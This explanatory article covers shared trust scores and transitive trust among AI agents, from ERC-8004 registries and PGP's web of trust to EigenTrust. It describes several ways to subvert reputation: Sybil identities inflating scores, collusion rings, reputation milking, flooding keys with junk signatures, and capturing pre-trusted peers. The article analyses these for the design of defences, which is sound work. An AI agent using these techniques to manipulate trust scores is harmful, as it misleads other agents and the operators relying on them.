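# Transitive trust and exclusion cascades among interacting AI agents

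## What a shared trust score is and how agents use it

A shared trust score is a number that sums up what many parties report about one party's past conduct, so that strangers can decide whether to deal with it. People have long used such scores, as when eBay buyers check a seller's feedback before they pay or lenders check a credit score before they lend. AI agents now face the same kind of choice. An *agent* here means a program, today usually built on a language model, that acts and deals with others on someone's behalf. Older work on networks uses the word for any party, human or machine. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent, such as an airline with a booking agent.

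Agents run by different operators often meet with no history between them. They can still do business through *transitive trust*, which means trusting a stranger because parties they already trust vouch for it. Transitive trust can also spread negative judgments, because agents that hear of one refusal may refuse the same agent, and may then turn away others that associate with it. An *exclusion cascade* is a chain of exclusions in which each one causes the next.

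### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small accounting firm's agent has to get 400 Polish invoices translated by evening and has $40 to spend. Three translation agents it has never dealt with offer to do the job. A public registry shows a trust score of 0.90 for the first and 0.67 for the second. The third registered yesterday and has no score.

The figures are invented, but the sequence is real enough. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe roughly this cycle for ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and other blockchains. It goes like this:

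1. There is a dealing. The accounting agent pays, and a translation agent returns the invoices.
2. The buyer files a *report*, meaning a stated rating of the other agent: say, 1 for good work and 0 for bad. A report need not rest on a real dealing. Unless the registry checks, a rival translator can post a 0 without having bought anything.
3. The registry, or some service that reads it, aggregates the reports. The simplest method is an average, so nine good reports out of ten give 0.90. More elaborate methods give some reporters more weight than others.
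4. Other agents read the resulting score.
5. Many of them apply a *gate*, a rule that allows dealings only with agents whose score or standing meets a threshold. If the accounting firm has set its gate at 0.8, the first translator passes and the second fails. For the third the firm needs some separate rule, since no score is neither a high score nor a low one.
6. The agents that pass get new jobs, and those jobs produce new reports.

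The last step matters because only agents that pass the gate go on producing evidence about themselves. Suppose the second translator has four good reports out of five, a score of exactly 0.80. A fault on the buyer's side then corrupts a file, the buyer blames the translator, and the score falls to four out of six, or 0.67. The translator now needs four good reports in a row to get back to 0.80, but the buyers who could provide them can no longer buy from it because its score is too low to pass their gates. The same bad report would lower the score of an established agent with 90 good reports out of 100 only from 0.90 to 0.89, and that agent could keep working.

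The second translator is a *false positive*, a sound agent wrongly marked as bad. If buyers generally come to treat it as unfit, that shared conclusion is the *network verdict* on it. A favourable network verdict can also be wrong. Suppose the first translator really had four good reports out of ten, and its operator then registered fifty fake customers that each posted a 1. The total is now 54 out of 60, or 0.90 again. Each fake customer is a *Sybil identity*, one of many identities that the same party secretly runs. A buyer that sees only the average can't tell this 0.90 from one based on genuine reports.

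### Trust in what, and whose score

An agent that has dealt with a partner before doesn't have to start from the registry. *Local trust* is how much one agent trusts another, based on its own dealings with it. If the accounting agent has used the same payroll agent five times without trouble, its local trust in that agent is high, whatever anyone else reports.

Local trust is usually trust for a particular task, and being good at a task is different from being a good judge of others. *Functional trust* is trust that a party will do a task well, such as translating Polish accurately. *Referral trust* is trust that a party judges others well, such as by recommending translators who turn out to be good. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a proposal for trust between agents that coordinate, lists whether to include an agent in a joint task and "Can I trust this agent's judgement about other agents?" as separate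 questions. An excellent translator may rate other agents carelessly, or deliberately underrate its competitors. So a scoring method that gives an agent's reports extra weight because the agent does good work assumes that the agent also judges others well, which may be false.

Scores can be global or personal. A *global score* is a single value for an agent, computed from many agents' reports and the same for every reader, like the 0.90 in the registry. A *personal score* depends on the reader's own position in the network. The accounting agent might count only reports from agents it has dealt with successfully and give the translator 0.60, while a law firm's agent with different contacts gives it 0.95. Global scores are easy to publish and useful to newcomers, but anyone who inflates one misleads every reader who relies on it. Fifty fake customers don't affect a personal score unless the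 reader has some reason to count their reports. However, a reader with few contacts may have to base its personal score on one report, or on none.

### Why an agent's own experience runs out

An agent's own dealings are in one respect the best evidence it can have, since no third party can forge them, but there are too few of them. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 within a few months of its launch, which makes about 14 billion possible pairs. Most of those registrations are placeholders with no working service behind them, but even a tenth of the agents would form over 140 million pairs. An agent that had dealt with a thousand others would still meet strangers most of the time.

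The basic case for sharing trust information is that a buyer acting alone needs many purchases to judge even one partner. A translator that botches one job in five has about a one-in-three chance of completing five jobs without a fault. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, a buyer needs fourteen purchases, which cost $560 at $40 each. Fourteen buyers who make one purchase each have the same evidence between them, provided they report honestly and mean the same thing by "good".

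The problem is milder inside a single company, because the company can keep one list of approved agents and one set of logs. Separate companies have no ready-made equivalent to share. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that participants in an open network can't count on a common identity provider, audit mechanism or reputation system. Agents also join and leave, so a partner may be gone before a buyer has learned much about it.

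A shared score informs buyers and also punishes agents that cheat. Suppose a translator makes $3 of profit on each job and has 500 customers who each come back once a year. If it cheats one of them and only that customer leaves, it loses $3 a year. If the customer's report pushes its score below the minimum that all 500 require, it loses $1,500 a year. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, call this an "implicit stake" because an agent that values its standing has something to lose, much as if it had put down a deposit.

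A seller that cheats and damages its trust score loses only the future trade that score would have brought. If it plans to disappear next month, it loses almost nothing by cheating on a large job paid in advance. Hu and Rong call a version of this "reputation milking", in which an actor behaves well until the stakes are high enough and then defects.

The two jobs also conflict. After one bad report about an otherwise good translator, buyers would learn the most by trying it again on something small, but punishing it requires them to stay away. A strict gate enforces the punishment whether or not the report was true, so the translator with the corrupted file loses its $1,500 just as the cheat does.

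### What exists for AI agents in late 2026

The best-developed parts of this infrastructure let agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, is a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July 2026 that its main software kits were being downloaded almost half a billion times a month. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before handing it tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol and it is in production use. On Huawei's devices, for instance, the built-in assistant can pass long-running jobs to agents inside apps.

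According to Xiong and colleagues, both protocols define how parties communicate but leave decisions about trust to the applications built on top. The translator writes its own agent card. Since version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, the card can carry a cryptographic signature, which lets a reader check who published it but not whether the translator exaggerated.

A second group of projects deals with names and identity. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) describes one of them, the Agent Name Service (ANS). An operator first proves that it controls an internet domain. Its agent then receives certificates, and the registration goes into a public log. When the agent later sends a request, the receiving system can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent holds the matching key. Eleven organisations, including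 GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Salesforce, were involved in November 2026, though the specifications are still drafts.

ANS has competitors. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals for putting agents into the internet's address book, including ones from the domain companies Verisign and Identity Digital. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, held a special session on the subject in July 2026, but it had not yet led to a working group. Some of the proposers sell or administer domain names, so they have a business interest in the outcome.

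Some systems store ratings in registries. The obvious example is ERC-8004, live on Ethereum since January 2026, which has separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. By mid-May it held more than 150,000 feedback records, but Xiong and colleagues concluded that these can't serve as a trust signal in their present form.

### Who an agent is and how it behaves

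*Verifiable identity for AI agents*, from Agent Name Service (ANS), says that the service establishes identity and applications decide what another agent may do. A translation agent that cheated nine customers yesterday will still pass all three ANS checks today, because it is registered, has not been revoked, and holds its key.

Reputation also depends on identity, because each report has to be attached to a particular agent. Otherwise the translator could escape a bad record by changing its name, or a dishonest agent could pose as the translator and leave it with the complaints. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should therefore go beyond a name or wallet address and tie together the operator, the service's address, the model or software version, authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Evidence of past behaviour is hard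 to establish, because a buyer can check a key or a domain on the spot but has to get that evidence from somebody who was there.

A domain check also does not eliminate Sybil identities. It shows that an agent belongs to a certain domain, but one operator can own fifty domains, so at best the check makes each fake customer a little more expensive.

### Other grounds for trust

Reputation is one of several reasons an agent might have for relying on a stranger. Hu and Rong sort these into six, which the translation job can illustrate:

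| Ground for trust | What the translator offers | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-description | An agent card that lists Polish | Whether any of it is true |
| Credentials | A certificate signed by a translators' association | Whether the association is careful, and whether the work is still as good as when it issued the certificate |
| Cryptographic proof | Evidence that a particular program processed these invoices | Whether the program translates well |
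| Staked money | A $200 deposit, forfeited for bad work | Who decides what counts as bad work, and what happens when cheating pays more than $200 |
| Reputation | A score of 0.90 from earlier buyers | Whether the reports are honest, and whether this job will be the first bad one |
| Limits on access | Work inside a system that exposes only the invoices | Bad work within those limits |

Reputation can cover qualities nobody knows how to prove, such as whether a translation reads well, and it changes as the agent changes. But it is slow and comes too late to protect the first victim. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would let reputation influence how agents rank each other and how often they run extra checks, but never make it the only requirement an agent must meet. For high-stakes actions, they want proof and staked money. They base this recommendation on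 a comparison of protocol designs, not an experiment.

An early draft of Ethereum's ERC-8004 also matches the checks to the stakes, which range from ordering a pizza at the low end to medical diagnosis at the high end. The stakes of the $40 translation are close to those of the pizza order. An arbiter or a cryptographic proof could easily cost more than the job, so the accounting agent will probably rely on only access limits and a score.

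## How trust passes along a chain of vouchers: PGP's web of trust

Users of encrypted email faced a narrow version of the stranger problem in the 1990s. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, gives each user a linked pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message to Alice with her public key, but only her private key, which she keeps secret, can decrypt it. She can also sign data with her private key, and anyone with her public key can check the signature.

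The weak point is getting the right public key. Suppose an eavesdropper makes a key with the name of Alice's lawyer on it, and Alice downloads it to encrypt a message to the lawyer. The eavesdropper can read the message even though the encryption works as intended. So before Alice uses a key, she needs to know whether it belongs to the person named on it.

### Signing keys and rating the signers

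Alice can check directly. Each key has a fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the key, and she can ask the lawyer to read it out to her. If it matches, she signs the lawyer's key with her own private key, which records the check and lets her notice any later tampering. As GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* points out, this becomes awkward when she has many correspondents or doesn't know them personally. (GnuPG is a free program that implements the PGP standard.) The *web of trust* lets her use checks that other people have made:

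1. People check each other's keys and sign the ones they are satisfied with.
2. Alice obtains a stranger's key together with the signatures on it.
3. She tells GnuPG how far she trusts each signer to check keys properly. The choices are unknown, none, marginal and full. These ratings are private, and GnuPG leaves them out when she exports a key.
4. GnuPG works out which keys are valid for her, meaning that she can take them to belong to the people they name.

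A key that Alice signed herself is valid. So is a key signed by one person she fully trusts or three she marginally trusts, provided the signers' own keys are valid and the path of signatures back to Alice's key is no longer than five steps. The current manual, GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, gives the same defaults (one, three and five), which users can change.

Suppose Alice has signed the keys of Bob, Carol and Dev and trusts each of them marginally. All three have signed the key of Eva, whom Alice has never met. Eva's key is then valid for Alice, two steps away from her own. If Dev hadn't signed it, it would have only two marginal signatures, too few to make it valid.

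Eva has signed Farid's key. That doesn't help Alice yet, because she hasn't rated Eva as a signer, and knowing that a key is really Eva's is no reason to think Eva checks other keys carefully. If Alice decides to trust Eva fully, Farid's key also becomes valid, three steps from Alice. If she later stops trusting Dev's checks, both Eva's key and Farid's lose their validity.

In PGP's basic system, the validity of keys passes down the chain, but Alice has to rate each signer's trustworthiness herself. PGP also has an optional "trust signature", which lets Bob pass on his confidence in Carol as a signer.

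A signer vouches only for the key owner's identity. If Eva showed Bob a genuine passport and the right fingerprint, he was correct to sign her key even if she is a swindler. Alice also can't learn much from the signature about how carefully Bob checked. GnuPG lets signers state this on a scale from 0 ("no particular claim") to 3 (extensive checks), but the default is 0. By default, GnuPG also accepts signatures at level 0 but ignores those at level 1, where the signer says they didn't verify the key.

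Whether a key counts as valid also differs from user to user. Another user, Omar, who has a valid key for Bob and trusts him fully, will accept Eva's key on Bob's signature alone. A user who has rated no signers will get no answer about Eva's key. EigenTrust, by contrast, computes one global score per party from everyone's ratings. Because PGP uses each user's own trust ratings, a crowd of strangers can't make a fake key valid for Alice unless she has chosen to trust some of them.

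The drawback is that she has to make these choices herself. According to the manual, anecdotal evidence suggests that even security-conscious users rarely do this thoroughly. They tend to accept a key the first time they see it and keep using it, which can reveal a later change of key but doesn't show that the first key was genuine.

### The keyserver attack of 2019

For a long time people got keys and the signatures on them from public keyservers, which are online directories that mostly copy each other's contents. Anyone could upload a signature on anyone else's key without the owner's consent. The main network's servers were designed never to delete anything, to stop governments from removing keys.

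In late June 2019, unknown attackers used this to attach tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known members of the PGP community, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. A user's copy of GnuPG could become too slow to use after fetching one of these keys. The keyservers had no way to remove the junk signatures.

None of this made a false key valid, since nobody had rated the junk signers as trustworthy. But GnuPG still had to process all the signatures before it could disregard them. In July 2019, GnuPG began to discard other people's signatures by default when fetching a key from a keyserver, keeping only those the key's owner had made. This is still the default for public keyservers, but not for LDAP servers, which are directories that organisations often run for their own staff.

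The fix considerably weakened the web of trust. The rule about one full or three marginal signers still applies, but users no longer get the signatures it needs from public keyservers unless they change a setting. Alice would have to get Bob's signature on Eva's key some other way, for instance from Eva. A registry of agent ratings runs the same risk if anyone can add unlimited reports to anyone else's record and every reader has to process them all.

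### Does trust in Bob justify trust in Carol?

Every link in a PGP chain certifies the same thing, that a key belongs to the person it names. In other chains, the kind of trust can change from link to link. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example of Alice, who trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob, who trusts Eric to fix his car. It doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child or her car. But if Bob has a good record of recommending mechanics and recommends Eric to her, she has some reason to trust Eric with the car. Her trust in Bob to judge mechanics is called referral trust, and Bob's trust in Eric to repair cars is called functional trust.

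Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected to accounts in which trust spreads without anyone choosing it. If trust were always transitive, Bob could add to the people Alice trusts without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives the example of Bob deciding to trust Rob, whom Alice believes to be an attacker. Alice would then trust Rob too, and if Bob kept his decision private, she might not find out until the damage was done.

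Christianson then sets out a tempting proof that trust is transitive and shows where it breaks. He defines trust as a rule of inference: Alice trusts Bob about a claim if she would believe it on learning that he said it. This combines trust in his honesty (if he says it, he believes it) with trust in his competence (if he believes it, she should too). The proof goes:

1. Carol makes a claim to Alice.
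2. Bob trusts Carol about such claims, so if he knew what Alice knows, he would believe this one.
3. Alice trusts Bob's competence, so she should believe whatever he would believe in light of the facts.
4. Alice should therefore believe the claim because Carol made it, which means that she trusts Carol.

None of these steps depends on Bob being honest. The mistake is in the second step, which assumes that Bob would understand Carol's words as Alice does.

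In Christianson's counterexample, adapted from the 1997 paper, Carol holds a backup copy of Bob's key. She faces a fatal shutdown while Bob is offline, and must either broadcast the key so that he can still get it or destroy it so that nobody else can. Bob trusts her to follow his policy, which Alice doesn't know. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes it literally. Alice ends up with a false belief, even though Bob was right to trust Carol and has told Alice nothing false.

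Christianson's other example is closer to ordinary business than coded messages, which are unlikely to matter when an accounting firm buys translations. Bob honestly recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. But Carol did so because she fancies him, and Alice gets a worse deal. A translation agent could likewise do its best work for a client with 10,000 documents a month and rush a $40 job from a stranger. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008) make the same point in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mother-in-law who treats Bob differently from her own daughter. Her trustworthiness depends on who is relying on her, so they think it is a mistake to merge Bob's and the daughter's views of her into one number.

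The usual reply is that trust is transitive under stated conditions, an approach that Jøsang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, set out to make precise. In Jøsang's later version there are two conditions:

- The last link in the chain must be functional trust, and every earlier link must be referral trust.
- The task at the last link must fall within what every earlier link covers. If Alice trusts Bob to recommend good mechanics, that covers somebody to change a wheel. If she trusts him only to recommend people who change wheels, it doesn't cover an engine repair.

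Jøsang also assumes that Bob actually makes a recommendation. The backup key case doesn't meet this condition, since Bob never recommended Carol's messages to Alice. The garage is a harder case because Bob did recommend it and both conditions hold. Alice should probably base her referral trust in Bob on how his recommendations have turned out for her. His honesty isn't enough, since he could be like the friend DeFigueiredo and colleagues mention, who is honest but too naive to judge the honesty of others.

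Christianson and Harbison reject automatic transitivity, while Jøsang defends only a conditional kind, so their positions are closer than they first appear. PGP partly meets Christianson and Harbison's objection because Alice rates the signers herself, although Christianson thinks webs of trust can still spread trust too far.

*Reliance* does pass down a chain automatically. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on the pilot, and therefore on the ground crew, whether the passenger knows it or not. If a translation agent subcontracts its work without telling the accounting firm, the firm relies on the subcontractor in the same way, but hasn't had the chance to decide whether to trust it.

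Agents built on language models seem able to follow the rules of conditional transitivity when given a description of the network. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, the newest of them GPT-5, on questions about artificial trust networks, including how trust passes along a chain. The best combinations of model and prompt answered over 97 per cent of the questions correctly. The questions got harder as the networks grew and covered longer periods, and the models were vulnerable to attackers who tampered with the network.

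### How much trust survives each link

If trust can pass along a chain under the right conditions, it should presumably weaken on the way. Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, is one way to calculate by how much. It represents trust as an opinion made up of belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which add up to 1. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008) calculates these from the number of good outcomes (*r*) and bad outcomes (*s*) an agent has seen. Belief is *r*/*n*, disbelief is *s*/*n* and uncertainty is 2/*n*, where *n* = *r* + *s* + 2, so an agent with no experience has an uncertainty of 1. The opinion can be turned into a single expected probability, *b* + *a* × *u*, where *a* is the base rate, the trust that a party would get without any evidence.

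Now suppose the accounting agent asks its payroll agent about a translator. Let *b*₁, *d*₁ and *u*₁ be the accounting agent's opinion of the payroll agent as a referrer, and *b*₂, *d*₂ and *u*₂ the payroll agent's opinion of the translator. The accounting agent's derived opinion of the translator is:

*b* = *b*₁ × *b*₂

*d* = *b*₁ × *d*₂

*u* = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ × *u*₂

This operation is called *discounting*. Suppose seven of the payroll agent's past referrals turned out well and one badly, which gives the accounting agent an opinion of (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) about its referrals. The payroll agent has had 17 good jobs and one bad one from the translator, which gives it an opinion of (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) about the translator. The accounting agent's derived opinion of the translator is then (0.595, 0.035, 0.37). With a base rate of 0.5, the payroll agent puts the probability of good work at 0.90,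 and the accounting agent, one step further away, puts it at 0.78.

The lost belief has become uncertainty, and disbelief hasn't grown. Even the accounting agent's *dis*trust of the payroll agent becomes uncertainty about the translator. That seems right, since praise from a poor judge is weak evidence and doesn't show that the translator is bad. One could instead assume that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, but Jøsang notes that such models have received little attention and soon involve several levels of deception.

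The formula treats disbelief the same way. If the payroll agent's opinion were reversed, with 0.85 disbelief, the accounting agent would derive a disbelief of 0.595 even though it had never hired the translator.

The base rate matters more as chains get longer. If only 10% of unknown translators are good, the accounting agent's 0.78 drops to 0.63, while the payroll agent's 0.90 drops only to 0.86.

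### Chains that share a link

An agent that gets one recommendation can look for others. Several chains together should be stronger than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they overlap. As a simplification, suppose each link's number is the chance that the link is sound, and that this chance is 0.9 for every link. Suppose also that links fail independently, a chain works only if all its links are sound, and one working chain is enough.

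| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that at least one chain works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chain of three links | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Three fully separate chains | 1 − (1 − 0.729)³ | 0.98 |
| Three chains that share their first link | 0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.81)³) | 0.89 |

In the last row, the accounting agent has asked only the payroll agent, which passed on what it heard through three other firms. If the payroll agent is unsound, all three chains fail. Treating the chains as independent would give a risk of 2 per cent, when the true figure is about 11 per cent. Adding more chains through the payroll agent hardly helps, since the result cannot exceed 0.9.

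GnuPG's rule counts signatures without checking that they come from different people. Suppose Alice fully trusts Bob, who has signed the keys of Hana, Ivo and Jun. Alice trusts those three marginally. If all three have signed Kim's key, GnuPG counts three signatures and accepts it. But if Bob was careless and an impostor holds the keys of Hana, Ivo and Jun, all three signatures come from one attacker.

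Checking the graph for shared links won't catch every case either. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, posted to GnuPG's mailing list, Jägenstedt (2013) suggested giving every key in the world marginal trust and requiring *n* signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive *n* people. Gillmor, later one of the two victims of the keyserver attack, replied that this doesn't work because one person can hold many keys. Recommenders can also be dependent in ways no graph records, for instance if they all read the same review.

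Jøsang and Bhuiyan handle the visible overlaps by requiring that each link appear only once in the calculation. In their example, Alice can reach David through Bob, through Claire, or through Bob and then Claire. The third route reuses Alice's link to Bob and Claire's link to David. One solution is to drop the least certain route. If every link has 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, the two short routes combine to give a belief of 0.895, compared with 0.729 for the long route alone.

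They also tried keeping both routes and dividing the evidence behind each reused link between them, since dropping a route looks wasteful. The result was least uncertain when the long route got none of the evidence, which is the same as dropping that route. They tested only one set of values and say a complete study is still needed.

As a simpler precaution, Jøsang also says agents should present only first-hand experience as their own and forward other agents' recommendations unaltered. If the payroll agent blends what it heard from three firms into one opinion of its own, the accounting agent can't tell where the evidence came from and may count some of it twice.

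### Delegation chains between AI agents

AI agents have another use for chains, which is to show that they are allowed to act for somebody. Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, proposes rules for this in an experimental Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. In TrustChain, each participant keeps a signed log of its dealings, and the other party to each dealing signs a matching entry in its own log. To delegate, one identity signs a proposal and the other signs an acceptance. The record sets three limits:

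- **Scope.** It lists the kinds of dealings the delegate may enter into. An empty list means no restriction.
- **Depth.** It states how many further levels of delegation the delegate may create, from zero to two.
- **Time.** It expires after at most 30 days.

Each further delegation must have a smaller depth allowance than the one above it and can't widen the scope. If an accounting firm lets its purchasing agent order translation and printing, that agent could authorise a helper to order translation but not to run the payroll. These limits prevent much of what Christianson and Harbison worried about, because the firm decides in advance how far agents can pass on its authority.

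The draft's treatment of trust is less convincing. It calculates a delegate's score by dividing the score of the party at the top of the chain by the number of that party's active delegations, regardless of the delegate's own record. If Alice has a score of 1.0 and delegates to Bob and Carol, each gets 0.5. If she revokes Bob's delegation, his score becomes 0 and Carol's rises to 1.0, although Carol has done nothing new.

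Dividing a trusted party's score among its delegates is meant to stop it from multiplying its trust by creating more of them. But each delegate's score then depends on how many delegates there are, which has little to do with how reliable any of them is. An accounting firm with a score of 0.9 and three delegated agents would give each agent 0.3, and all three would fail a gate that requires 0.8.

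The score is also calculated directly from the top of the chain, with no discount for distance, so a helper two levels down gets the same score as the purchasing agent that appointed it. As the rule is worded, the division counts only the top party's own delegations, so the purchasing agent could appoint ten helpers with 0.3 each. This seems to bring back the multiplication that the split is meant to prevent.

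Delegators have a reason to choose carefully. If a delegate is recorded as having committed fraud by signing contradictory entries in the log, the delegator's own score falls to zero, even if the delegator has already revoked the delegation. Revocation needs only the delegator's signature and applies the next time anyone computes the delegate's score. But agents can compute scores offline from stored logs, so an agent that hasn't yet received the revocation may keep accepting the delegate until the delegation expires.

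## EigenTrust: one score computed from everyone's ratings

PGP leaves each user to decide whose judgment to trust, whereas EigenTrust computes this from the ratings themselves. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks like Gnutella, where users' computers, or *peers*, download files directly from each other. Saboteurs answered almost any search with a broken or fake file. They could make unlimited new fakes, so it made more sense to identify the peers sending them than to identify each fake file.

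### From ratings to scores

The algorithm starts with local trust. Each peer *i* counts its good and bad dealings with every other peer *j*:

*s*ᵢⱼ = satisfactory dealings − unsatisfactory dealings

Suppose agent A has had ten good dealings and one bad one with agent P, three good and two bad with M, and one good and three bad with N. A's local trust is then 9 in P, 1 in M and −2 in N.

Adding up everyone's raw numbers would be unsafe, because M could claim a local trust of a million in its friend N. EigenTrust therefore sets negative values to zero and divides each peer's ratings by their total:

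*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

A's ratings become 0.9 for P, 0.1 for M and 0 for N. Every peer's ratings now add up to 1, so M can give N a rating of at most 1, no matter how many good dealings it invents.

A peer can then ask the peers it trusts for their ratings, and weight each answer by its own trust in whoever gave it. Peer *i*'s trust in peer *k* becomes:

*t*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ × *c*ⱼₖ

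This covers friends of friends. Repeating the step brings in *their* friends, and so on through the network. If the network is well enough connected, the values eventually stop changing, and every peer arrives at the same list of global scores no matter whom it asked first. Each peer's score is the sum of the ratings it has received, weighted by the raters' own scores. As an equation, this is *t* = *C*ᵀ *t*, where *t* is the list of scores and *C* is the table of normalised ratings. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector, hence the name EigenTrust.

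This weighting treats functional trust as referral trust. Kamvar and colleagues expect peers who send good files to rate other peers honestly too.

A simpler way to read a peer's score is as the share of time an inspector would spend there in the long run while walking from peer to peer. The inspector chooses each next stop at random, in proportion to the current peer's ratings. From A, the inspector goes to P nine times out of ten and to M once. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, uses the same walk with links in place of ratings, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes EigenTrust as that idea applied to peer-to-peer networks.

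If M and N rate only each other, an inspector who wanders from A to M can never leave the pair.

### Pre-trusted agents and a worked example

EigenTrust's remedy is to name a few *pre-trusted agents*, such as the network's designers or first users, and regularly send the inspector back to them. The full formula is:

*t* = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ *t* + *a* *p*

At each step, the inspector jumps back to a pre-trusted agent with probability *a* and otherwise follows a rating; *p* gives each pre-trusted agent's share of those jumps. If a peer trusts nobody, the algorithm treats that peer as trusting the pre-trusted agents.

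Take the four agents from above, with *a* = 0.2 and P as the only pre-trusted agent. P trusts only A. A gives 0.9 to P and 0.1 to M. M and N trust only each other. The calculation starts with all the trust at P and applies the formula again and again:

| Round | P | A | M | N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
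| 3 | 0.315 | 0.621 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.353 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Final | 0.472 | 0.377 | 0.084 | 0.067 |

In round 2, for instance, M receives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064. This is A's rating of M times A's score in round 1, multiplied by 0.8 to account for the 20 per cent chance of a jump. The scores take about 30 rounds to settle to three decimals. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues needed fewer than ten rounds.

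With *a* = 0, M and N would end up with all the trust, because a tenth of A's trust goes to them at each step and none comes back. With *a* = 0.2 they hold 15 per cent between them, but they still gain from rating each other. If N were absent and M rated nobody, M's trust would go to P and M would score only 0.034. With N present, M scores 0.084 and N scores 0.067, even though A's own dealings with N were mostly bad.

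This is because an inspector who reaches the pair now makes five stops there on average before jumping back to P. A ring like this can multiply the trust that outsiders give it by up to 1/*a*, but without outside trust it has nothing to multiply, so if A stopped trusting M, the scores of both M and N would fall to zero. A larger *a* would also reduce the ring's gains, but it would make everyone's score depend more on the opinions of the pre-trusted agents.

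The pre-trusted agents are the weak point. If an attacker took over P and made it trust only M, A's score would fall to zero, while M's would rise to 0.444 and N's to 0.356. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) objects to EigenTrust partly because pre-trusted peers are an obvious target and may not stay trustworthy even if they fend off attacks. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a pre-trusted peer inside a ring would compromise the results. They suggest having very few pre-trusted peers but leave open how to choose them. Other peers don't need to know which peers are pre-trusted, and it was rarely possible to tell from the scores in the simulations, because pre-trusted peers had high scores but seldom the highest.

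### Who does the calculation

EigenTrust has several other peers, called *score managers*, compute each peer's score. File-sharing networks were built to work without a central server, and a dishonest peer that computed its own score from its neighbours' messages could report a higher one. A mathematical function turns each peer's identifier into positions in the network, and the peers at those positions manage its score. A peer can't choose its managers, and the managers don't know whose score they are computing. Anyone who wants the score asks all of them and takes the majority answer.

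According to Kamvar and colleagues, a coalition of more than about 40 per cent of the network could influence the results of this vote. A coalition smaller than half the network can do this because some peers will, by chance, have mostly dishonest managers. With three randomly chosen managers per peer, a 40 per cent coalition would hold a majority of the managers for about 35 per cent of peers, and a 10 per cent coalition for about 3 per cent.

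Kamvar and colleagues consider such a large coalition unlikely unless one attacker creates thousands of Sybil identities. To prevent that, they would make every new peer solve a puzzle that computers can't, such as reading distorted text in an image. That won't work in a network of AI agents, where the legitimate members are programs too.

### Choosing a partner by score

The obvious way to use the scores is to download from the highest-scoring peer that has the file. Kamvar and colleagues tried this in a network of 20 honest peers, and one peer ended up with almost all the requests it was able to answer. Early downloads from it had led to good ratings, which brought it more downloads and still more ratings. A different peer dominated in each run, so luck probably played a large part in which one did.

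When peers instead chose download sources at random, with chances proportional to score, the peer that had dominated handled 8 per cent of the traffic, not far above an equal share of 5 per cent. This method kept out bad files just as well.

Newcomers would still never be chosen, because they start with a score of zero. The algorithm therefore picks a peer with a score of zero 10 per cent of the time, whereas a strict gate would never pick one. Kamvar and colleagues chose this figure from experience, as a compromise between giving newcomers too few chances and giving saboteurs too many.

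An attacker can abuse the reserved share by repeatedly creating new peers that each send one bad file and disappear. These peers have no reputation to lose, and they can outnumber honest newcomers so heavily that the honest ones are almost never chosen.

### Simulated attacks

The attack simulations had a base set-up of 60 ordinary honest peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and 42 malicious peers, though the numbers varied between experiments. Malicious peers started with ten connections each and ordinary honest peers with two, so the malicious peers received more requests. Honest peers mistakenly sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time, for instance by mislabelling it. A peer that received a bad file tried other sources until it got a good one. The simulation recalculated the scores after every 50 rounds of requests.

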